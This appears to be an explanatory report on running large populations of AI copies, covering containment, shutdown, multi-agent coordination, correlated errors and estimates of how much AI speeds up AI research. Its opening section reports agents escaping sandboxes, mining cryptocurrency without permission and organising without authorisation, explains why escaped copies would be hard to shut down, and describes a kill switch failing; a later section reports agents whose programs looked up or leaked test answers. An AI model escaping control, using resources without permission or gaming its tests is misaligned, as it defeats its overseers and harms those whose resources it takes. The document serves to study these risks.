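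An escaped population that stole money or hijacked chips would shift the cost to its victims. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### Who can switch it off

An escaped population gains independence for all this trouble. *The Closing Window* argues that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous model that could replicate by itself might be extraordinarily difficult. Closing the developer's own data centre would not be enough, because each surviving copy could start more. Air and colleagues point out that copying a model produces visible signs, such as large file transfers and unusual chip use, but that these look much like ordinary AI work. They also cite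 a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that limiting what a system could do might become much harder once it could replicate and adapt.

Inside the company, staff can log what the copies write, withdraw their permissions, retrain the model, or pause and delete every session. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks all of OpenAI's research inference and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. OpenAI designed the system to stop the models if the system itself breaks down. The company could not halt an escaped population this way, but escaping would probably leave that population smaller, slower or less capable.

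OpenAI has already stopped work on its most advanced models more than once. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Another model escaped a restricted training environment the following month, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October. But the company's kill switch failed during the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so a decision to stop the copies may not take effect if the equipment fails.

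If that equipment works, a company's population keeps its chips, electricity, repairs, fast links and funding only as long as the developer agrees to provide them. The same is true of new training, and of access to the weights unless a copy already exists outside the company. Agents running on company machines without permission lose the same things once someone notices and acts. A developer that rents its data centres also depends on their owners to keep them running.

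## How thousands of copies divide and coordinate work

If 100,000 sessions ran without sharing information, they would repeat a lot of the same work. To complete one large project with them, a developer needs a way to divide the work and combine the results. Developers largely do this with tools that human programmers were already using.

### From one goal to a thousand tasks

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 Claude agents that had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A smaller team of agents had already written a Lean proof using a specialised platform and some human direction. Anthropic wanted to know whether a larger team could do it without the platform or human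 direction.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. With the tools the agents had, a typical task goes roughly like this:

1. The lead divides a milestone into smaller statements and records them as tasks in a shared database.
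2. A helper claims a task. The database can process competing claims one at a time, so two helpers that reach for the same task don't both get it.
3. The helper works in its own session on its own virtual machine. It edits a private version of the project's files, called a branch, so its half-finished work can't break anyone else's.
4. When the proof passes Lean's checks, the helper submits it to the main version of the project, where a grading program checks it again.
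5. The helper logs the finished task and any useful notes in the database, and other helpers can build on the new result.

During the run, the lead also received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and none of the agents had internet access. All of this was authorised, though agents can organise themselves without permission, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026.

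A long task can outlast the copy that started it, because everything a copy reads and writes takes up room in its context. Before the context is full, the controlling program can have the copy summarize what it has tried and what remains, then start a new copy with that summary and the original task. The new copy has the same skills, but all it knows about the earlier work is what's in the summary and the project's files. If the old copy forgot to mention that an approach had failed, the new one may well try it again. A team of copies that works for days therefore depends on written records much more than a human team does.

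### What copies have in common

Because copies share their weights, they also share habits. If one tends to declare a job finished too early, they all do. But each copy has its own context, so when one discovers a useful shortcut, it has to write it down and the others have to read the note before they can use it.

Copies of one model can behave differently. A model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, and a small difference early on can lead two sessions to different plans. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* reports a test in which 30 agents each planned a new analysis of the same published data on gene activity in a bacterium. The agents used three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with ten agents per model. They produced 18 different plans, so some copies of the same model must have made different plans.

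Identically trained copies are quicker to hire than people, and they are interchangeable, so the lead can give any task to any helper without first learning who is good at what. Briefing them is also cheap. If 1,000 employees each spend half an hour reading a document, the company loses 500 hours of work. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for text that Claude Fable 5.2 reads, so giving 1,000 copies a 10,000-token briefing costs $80. The cost can be lower because copies that start from identical text can share the stored results of processing it.

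A developer can copy experience too. Whatever an agent has learned from a day of reading a codebase is in its context, and a program can start 1,000 new sessions from that text. All 1,000 sessions also start with any mistakes in it.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, sending a well-defined request and getting back a result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Current agents therefore work better as a lead with helpers than as a group of equals.

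### The cost of staying coordinated

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The company says the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. These attempts produced only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The project succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University's DAPLab. The lab describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and any other agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Anthropic found this particularly helpful against "memory degradation", because an agent that had forgotten the overall plan could get its next task from the tree.

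The tree also reduced duplicated effort, a particular risk for copies because their shared habits lead them to try the same things first. Prove2Me kept a plain-language description of every statement, so agents could search for a result before proving it again. Even so, the first proof ran to 13 million lines, and the later team of 1,000 wrote one a seventh as long. The newer model and the list of milestones may explain some of the difference, but the first team probably also wrote a lot that it didn't need.

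Agents working in parallel can also make conflicting edits. If one agent changes a definition while another is writing a proof that relies on the old version, each piece of work passes its checks alone, but the two fail together. Git, which Martin's team used to manage its files, can detect when two agents have changed the same lines, but not when changes in different files contradict each other, so somebody has to rebuild and test the combined version. Prove2Me avoided many such conflicts by keeping each statement and its proof in separate files.

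Reading messages takes up more of each agent's context as the team grows. If each of a thousand agents posted one 100-token message an hour and read everyone else's, each would read about 100,000 tokens an hour. That would fill a 128,000-token context in less than 80 minutes, leaving no room for the work itself. Sending everything to the lead doesn't solve this, because a single 200-token report from each of 999 helpers comes to about 200,000 tokens. The lead could appoint deputies to summarise the reports, but a deputy might leave out something important. A database lets an agent look up only the lines it needs.

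Hardware also limits how many agents can run together. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin says this is why each of the 1,000 agents got its own virtual machine.

### Why 100 votes can be worth fewer than five

Spare copies can check one another's work. This helps less if they make the same mistakes.

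Suppose a company asks 100 copies whether a piece of code is safe, and each copy gets such questions right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would fail only about once in 45,000 questions, even counting ties as failures.

Suppose training has left the model with a blind spot, so that every copy gives the wrong answer on 20% of questions. On the other 80%, each copy is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest. A single copy is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the majority is wrong on every question in the blind spot, so asking 100 copies instead of one reduces the error rate only from 30% to 20%, and asking a million would not reduce it further. Three independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time, would have a majority error rate of 21.6%, so the 100 copies do barely better than three such people.

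A similar calculation applies when copies estimate a quantity, such as how long a training run will take, and the company averages their answers. Let n be the number of copies and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If the copies are equally accurate, their average is as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

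independent estimates. With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8.

| Correlation between errors | What 100 copies are worth | What 10,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

However many copies the company adds, they are never worth more than 1 ÷ ρ independent estimates, where ρ is the correlation between copies. At a correlation of 0.2, even 10,000 copies are worth only five independent estimates.

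These correlations are illustrations, and the real figure will vary by type of question. The 18 different plans in the bacterial study suggest that copies vary a good deal when a task leaves room for choice. But copies can choose different methods and still make the same mistake, for example if they all fail to detect that the data are mislabelled. A company can lower the correlation by using reviewers built on different models or giving each reviewer different evidence. It can also use a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

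### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean provides such a check, because it rejects a false step in a proof even if 1,000 agents all accept it. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to large teams of copies. Two of the biggest projects so far have been formalisations, which turn a proof written for people into one that a computer can check.

Dozens of agents produced Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

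Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it doesn't flag a false statement before an agent tries to prove it. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true as written before starting work on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a false claim, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the fourth, an agent saw that a lemma a colleague had marked as a few days' work needed a theorem listed in the project plan as months of work. These agents all ran on the same model, so a second copy can sometimes catch what the first one missed, especially if it hasn't followed the first one's reasoning.

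The team of 1,000 finished its proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team, and used a third as many output tokens. It therefore generated text about three times as fast, although it had at least ten times as many agents if the earlier "dozens" means fewer than 100. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the first proof's 6 billion tokens would cost $240,000 and the second's 2 billion would cost $80,000. The second team also had a newer model and a head start from the first team's results, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the number of agents.

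The largest project of this kind is a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code. The agents started from a plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents this plan as a map of 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the work was divided into about 380 small tasks.

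Axiom found 34 places where the formal proof had to depart significantly from the published record. The most serious was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu traces the problem to a false claim in a 1986 proof, which human readers had apparently missed for 40 years. Human experts who learn from the same papers can evidently miss the same errors too. The project avoided the problem by taking a different route and proved a new theorem along the way.

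In both cases, mathematicians had already worked out a proof, so the people and agents planning the work knew roughly which pieces they needed. A research project whose answer nobody knows is harder to divide, and there is rarely a way to check its results as dependably as Lean checks a proof.

### Research without a proof checker

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced a project with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. PerturbAI had recorded how millions of mouse brain cells respond when researchers disrupt genes associated with disease. The data are easy to divide because an agent can study the effects of disrupting one gene without waiting for results on the others. According to ifeng's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), agents analysed the cells' responses, searched the scientific literature, and then combined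 their findings into a map of genes, effects and possible mechanisms.

EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents analyzed the data in 32 minutes. One lead linked the gene Dctn1 to cholesterol production, and possibly to the loss of brain cells in disease. The researchers projected that one person would need months to a year to do the same work, based on assumed rather than measured reading times.

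Experts also compared 20 pairs of reports, one from the many-agent system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgements, they preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, with five ties. These judgements measure how convincing the experts found the explanations, and laboratory experiments are still needed to test whether the explanations are true. The comparison may also have been unequal. In the largest task, the many agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, so part of the advantage could come from reading more.

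A longer experiment let agents choose more of the work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a chat system and a server for papers. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models, and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they created.

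The agents were good at checking results when they could run the code. In the journal that one laboratory's agents founded, an agent editor read the code behind three papers and within 15 minutes found that none of the programs did what its paper claimed. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to compute. Another agent then audited its own paper, found that answers had leaked into its test, and withdrew it.

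Agents that read only the text of a paper were much less reliable. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 deliberately broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those openly discussed the weakness. When an editor turned the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion, but nobody could tell which ones would do so without running the programs. Maier also notes that many agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have fixed this.

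The population was weaker at producing new ideas. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model can keep learning without forgetting) with 166 human papers on the subject. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a test, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. This comparison favours the humans, because their papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies had passed no similar selection. Against a broader set of 202 human preprints, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a 10-point scale, though the judges in that comparison were AI models.

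The agents also built on one another's work less than their numbers might suggest. Their chains of citations were not longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores tended to converge on whichever approach took the lead first and tried fewer alternatives. If 900 agents all follow the first promising idea, most of them add little to the search.

### When more agents help

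A fair comparison between one agent and many has to account for computing power, since a larger team may do better merely because it uses more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems* made this comparison for agents searching for security flaws in software. According to 冷眸 (2026), whose *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* is a detailed Chinese account of the study, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects and discussed their findings on a shared forum. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new.

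With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents that searched in parallel without coordinating found 21 using about 6.5 million. That is roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw for the coordinated group and 310,000 for the independent agents, but the coordinated group also searched parts of the software that the independent agents had not been asked to search. Within the same parts, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Coordination let the group decide where to look and develop specialists. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company with enough money might want to use both.

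Adding agents helped less when parts of the job depended on each other. In Anthropic's experiments on shared code, adding agents did not automatically speed up the work, and some groups avoided conflicts by dividing the work so completely that their agents hardly cooperated. Groups also struggled when each agent held only some of the facts needed for a decision. 冷眸 reports that even the best groups picked the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Making the agents more sceptical led them to dismiss correct objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate.

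*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested agents that worked for different people and had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each person had an agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other people's requests. A team leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than simply trying again. Research copies inside a company usually share an employer and a goal, so they should have fewer of these conflicts, but two teams that need the same chips could still have them.

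Some AI research is easy to divide among many agents, and some is not. A developer can give 500 variations of a training method to 500 agents, because each test can run independently and produces a score. Working out why a large training run keeps failing is harder to divide, since each test depends on the result of the last one and the important clue may be in any of several logs. One agent that has read all the logs may find the cause sooner than 500 agents that have each read a few pages.

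## How much research a large population of copies produces

If a developer replaced 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 copies, each working 30 times as fast as a person, it would get 3,000 times as much thinking but a much smaller increase in progress. Some copies would repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results, and testing their ideas would take additional computing power. Economists have a simple formula for each of these limits. The copies would speed up progress about 17 times or only about twice, depending on which formula fits AI research better.

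### The parallel penalty

When more workers tackle the same problem at once, each of them usually adds less. This loss is the parallel penalty, and a simple way to allow for it is

effective labour = speed × (number of copies)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) expresses how well the work divides. If λ is 1, twice as many copies do twice as much. If it is 0.5, twice as many copies do only 1.41 times as much, and doubling the output takes four times as many. If it is 0, extra copies add nothing. With λ at 0.5, the comparison works out as follows:

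100,000 copies at 30 times human speed: 30 × √100,000 ≈ 9,490

1,000 people at human speed: 1 × √1,000 ≈ 31.6

Ratio: 9,490 ÷ 31.6 ≈ 300

The penalty removes nine-tenths of the 3,000-fold advantage. The ratio would be about 750 if λ were 0.7 and about 120 if λ were 0.3.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. In Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the second team had about ten times as many agents and was nine times as fast. That would imply a λ of about 0.95 if the extra agents were the only cause, but the second team had other advantages too. For diagnosing a failed training run, λ may be close to zero.

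The formula doesn't penalize speed as it does headcount, because one fast researcher has nobody to coordinate with. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a tenfold speed-up to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person, and with λ at 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to match a tenfold speed-up.

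This gives a developer a reason to run fewer, faster copies. On the rack of chips described earlier, 870 fast copies write as many tokens as 10,000 slow ones, but with λ at 0.5 they supply more than three times as much effective labour. Cutting the number further, to 100, would lose about half of that labour.

### Adding experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, often small ones, and comparing the results. The computing power for this is called experiment compute, and it is separate from the computing power that runs the copies. Suppose the company replaces its 1,000 people with 100,000 copies but keeps the same amount of experiment compute. Labour rises 300-fold, and the effect on progress depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

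Economists describe such relationships with production functions, which turn quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function. It raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. With equal shares for labour and compute, both powers are one half:

progress = √labour × √experiment compute = √300 × √1 ≈ 17

Under this function, a 1% increase in labour always raises progress by about 0.5%, however much labour the company already has, so progress has no ceiling. A company with few chips can always make up for the shortage with enough labour, though it needs more and more of it.

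The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general. Its elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, illustrates the two extremes with butter and margarine, which replace each other easily, and left and right shoes, which don't. With equal shares, the function is

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

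A σ of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. A σ of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, so

progress = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 300 + ½ ÷ 1) ≈ 2

The same arithmetic applies to a project that spends six months on thinking and then six months on running experiments. Thinking 300 times as fast reduces the first half to less than a day, but the experiments still take six months, so the project finishes about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could not more than double the project's speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. The Decoder applies it to the bottleneck in human code review at Anthropic.

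| Elasticity (σ) | Progress with 300 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 6.8 times | 16 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 17 times | none |
| 1.5 | 57 times | none |

The effect of the parallel penalty varies widely between rows of this table. Without it, labour would rise 3,000-fold instead of 300-fold. Progress under the Cobb-Douglas function would then be 55 times as fast instead of 17, but with σ at 0.5 it would still be only twice as fast.

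The copies also need chips. If they took half the chips previously used for experiments, the Cobb-Douglas gain would fall from 17 times to 12 times. With σ at 0.5, 100,000 fast copies would achieve no more than the 1,000 people they replaced.

The equal shares are also an assumption. If labour's share were 80%, the ceiling with σ at 0.5 would rise from 2 to 5. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that uses the Cobb-Douglas form with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those exponents, 300 times the labour would give 23 times the progress.

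### Why rapid self-improvement depends on the formula

Some researchers expect AI systems to improve the software behind AI, producing more capable systems that would improve it further. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe this as a recursive feedback loop and attribute the idea to a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. The loop could in principle run on a fixed stock of chips, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, or faster ones.

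Suppose the copies find an improvement that halves the cost of running them. With the Cobb-Douglas function and λ at 0.5, research speeds up by 19% if the company uses the improvement to double the number of copies, and by 41% if it doubles their speed instead. Faster research brings the next improvement sooner. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the process accelerates only if the gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty.

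With σ at 0.5, going from 300 to 600 times the original labour would speed up research by less than 0.2%, because experiments already take up nearly all the time. The loop would stall until the company bought more chips or found a way to learn more from each experiment. People who agree about how capable the copies will be can therefore disagree about whether they will cause an explosion in AI progress, if they assume different values of σ.

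### What five researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports early interviews on this question, held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, while its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

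Each researcher first recalled a project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how quickly the company could make progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

That range is close to what the formulas give. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed, with λ at 0.5, supply about 164 times as much effective labour. This produces a 13-fold speed-up under the Cobb-Douglas function and a 2-fold speed-up under the CES function with σ at 0.5, so the interviews can't show which function is right. The interviewers also spoke to only five researchers, found through their own networks, who probably expected faster progress than most researchers did. The interviews are more useful as a record of the reasons the five gave for their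 answers.

Most of the five said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said experiments were already queued for chips, so more thinking would not help enormously. Another doubted that a company could run many small experiments instead of a few large ones, because some methods work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

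But the researchers also described many ways to get more out of each experiment. Copies could watch every run constantly and stop the ones that were failing. They could also catch subtle mistakes, including wasteful ones such as finishing an experiment before realising that it was designed to answer the wrong question. One researcher suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing better ones could matter a lot. Another replied that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

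### The dispute over compute

Forethought and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expect extra labour to increase research output greatly. Eth and Davidson argued from past rates of algorithmic progress that software improvements could be self-reinforcing without more hardware. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project combines labour and compute in a way similar to the Cobb-Douglas function, which puts no ceiling on what extra labour can produce. Even so, the forecast by Dean, a member of the group, allots nearly six times as much computing power to experiments as to running the AI researchers.

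Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which is a strong argument on their side. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. Some research needs little computing power anyway. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, was limited more by a shortage of talent than of chips.

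Sceptics reply that experiments grow along with the models. A method that works on last year's model may fail on one ten times larger, so a company has to keep testing at sizes close to the frontier, and those tests keep getting more expensive. Chan and colleagues cite three works on such compute limits, by Erdil and Barnett, by Whitfill and Wu, and by Ho. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute by fitting CES functions to data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In their basic version, labour and compute came out as substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for missing chips. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, the two came out as complements, so extra researchers would add little without more chips.

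Which of their two results is right depends on whether researchers need a certain number of experiments or a certain number of frontier-sized experiments. A decade of data from four companies is too little to settle that. The data also all come from a period when companies changed the ratio of researchers to chips gradually. An elasticity that fits those changes may not hold after a sudden 300-fold increase in labour, since a company might use up the easy ways of saving compute and then find no others.

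In practice, experiment compute will not stay fixed. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which with Greenblatt's exponents would by itself increase research input about 1.6 times a year. The copies can also earn money to buy more chips. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. This weakens the case that compute will hold research back for long. But chips take time to make and install, so the pace of research would then depend on the supply of hardware, which takes much longer to expand than software takes to copy.

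### Code and productivity

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but most of these figures do not measure the speed of progress.

Public benchmarks measure what a model can do. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a test that supplies the code and data behind published papers. Fifteen months later, they had nearly mastered it. Anthropic acknowledges that such scores cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies.

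One such piece of evidence is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa worked out what this might mean for research. Assume that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped them with anything else. The Cobb-Douglas function, this time combining coding with a researcher's other work, then gives

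8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. Experiments still limit the company as a whole, and Greenblatt's power of 0.55 for labour reduces the gain further, to

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

Eight times as much code thus becomes less than twice as much research.

The figure of 2.8 depends little on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If other work were the main obstacle, researchers would spend less time coding, and the code would have grown 8 times only if AI had made coding far more than 8 times as fast. That would free a lot of time for the other work. This result applies only to the split between coding and a researcher's other tasks, so it does not help to choose between the functions for labour and experiment compute.

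The quality of the code is a more serious problem. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the middle of that range, the real increase is 4.4 times. In a version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers would then be only about twice as productive. People may also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a new statistical analysis of a whole project to check one result. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but other researchers at METR disagree with the assumptions.

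Asking people how much faster they work is not much better. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR tried again with newer tools, but by February 2026 it had found that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. So the people who gained most from AI were probably missing from the results, and METR considered its new data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

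Anthropic's own surveys have similar weaknesses. In March 2026, the median respondent to one survey reported producing 4 times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as a gain equal to having every technical employee do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It judged a gain of that size very unlikely. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that another Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

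### The share of work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's measured AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure as one of three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development. The other two cover how agents are overseen and how computing power is divided.

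The jump in six months is strong evidence that Anthropic was handing over more responsibility, but the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a company has 100 projects, all led by people, and lets agents lead 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have started. AI now leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 are no faster. Suppose instead that agents take over 26 of the original 100 and finish them instantly, while people do the other 74 one after another at their old pace. The whole set takes 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If AI also helps people with the projects they still lead, the gain could be larger while the share stays at 26%.

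A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company chooses to do. The fraction is more useful for showing how much human direction remains, though extrapolating from it is risky even for that purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and approaches full automation by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first ones, but a company would normally hand over the easiest tasks first.

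### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving rather than counting code or tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

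METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

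Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration visible. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the launch of Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

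AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. AI could do far less research then, so a good new idea can produce an acceleration of this size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from people working with AI, rather than from a population of copies doing research alone.

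Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose what kinds of evidence were missing, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for much of the rest. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

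The redactions may also have hidden some disagreement about how to interpret the data. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

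### What a doubling would mean

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its result to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Models improve because companies use more training compute and find better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old pace of improvement and compute keeps growing as before, doubling that pace requires algorithms to advance three times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

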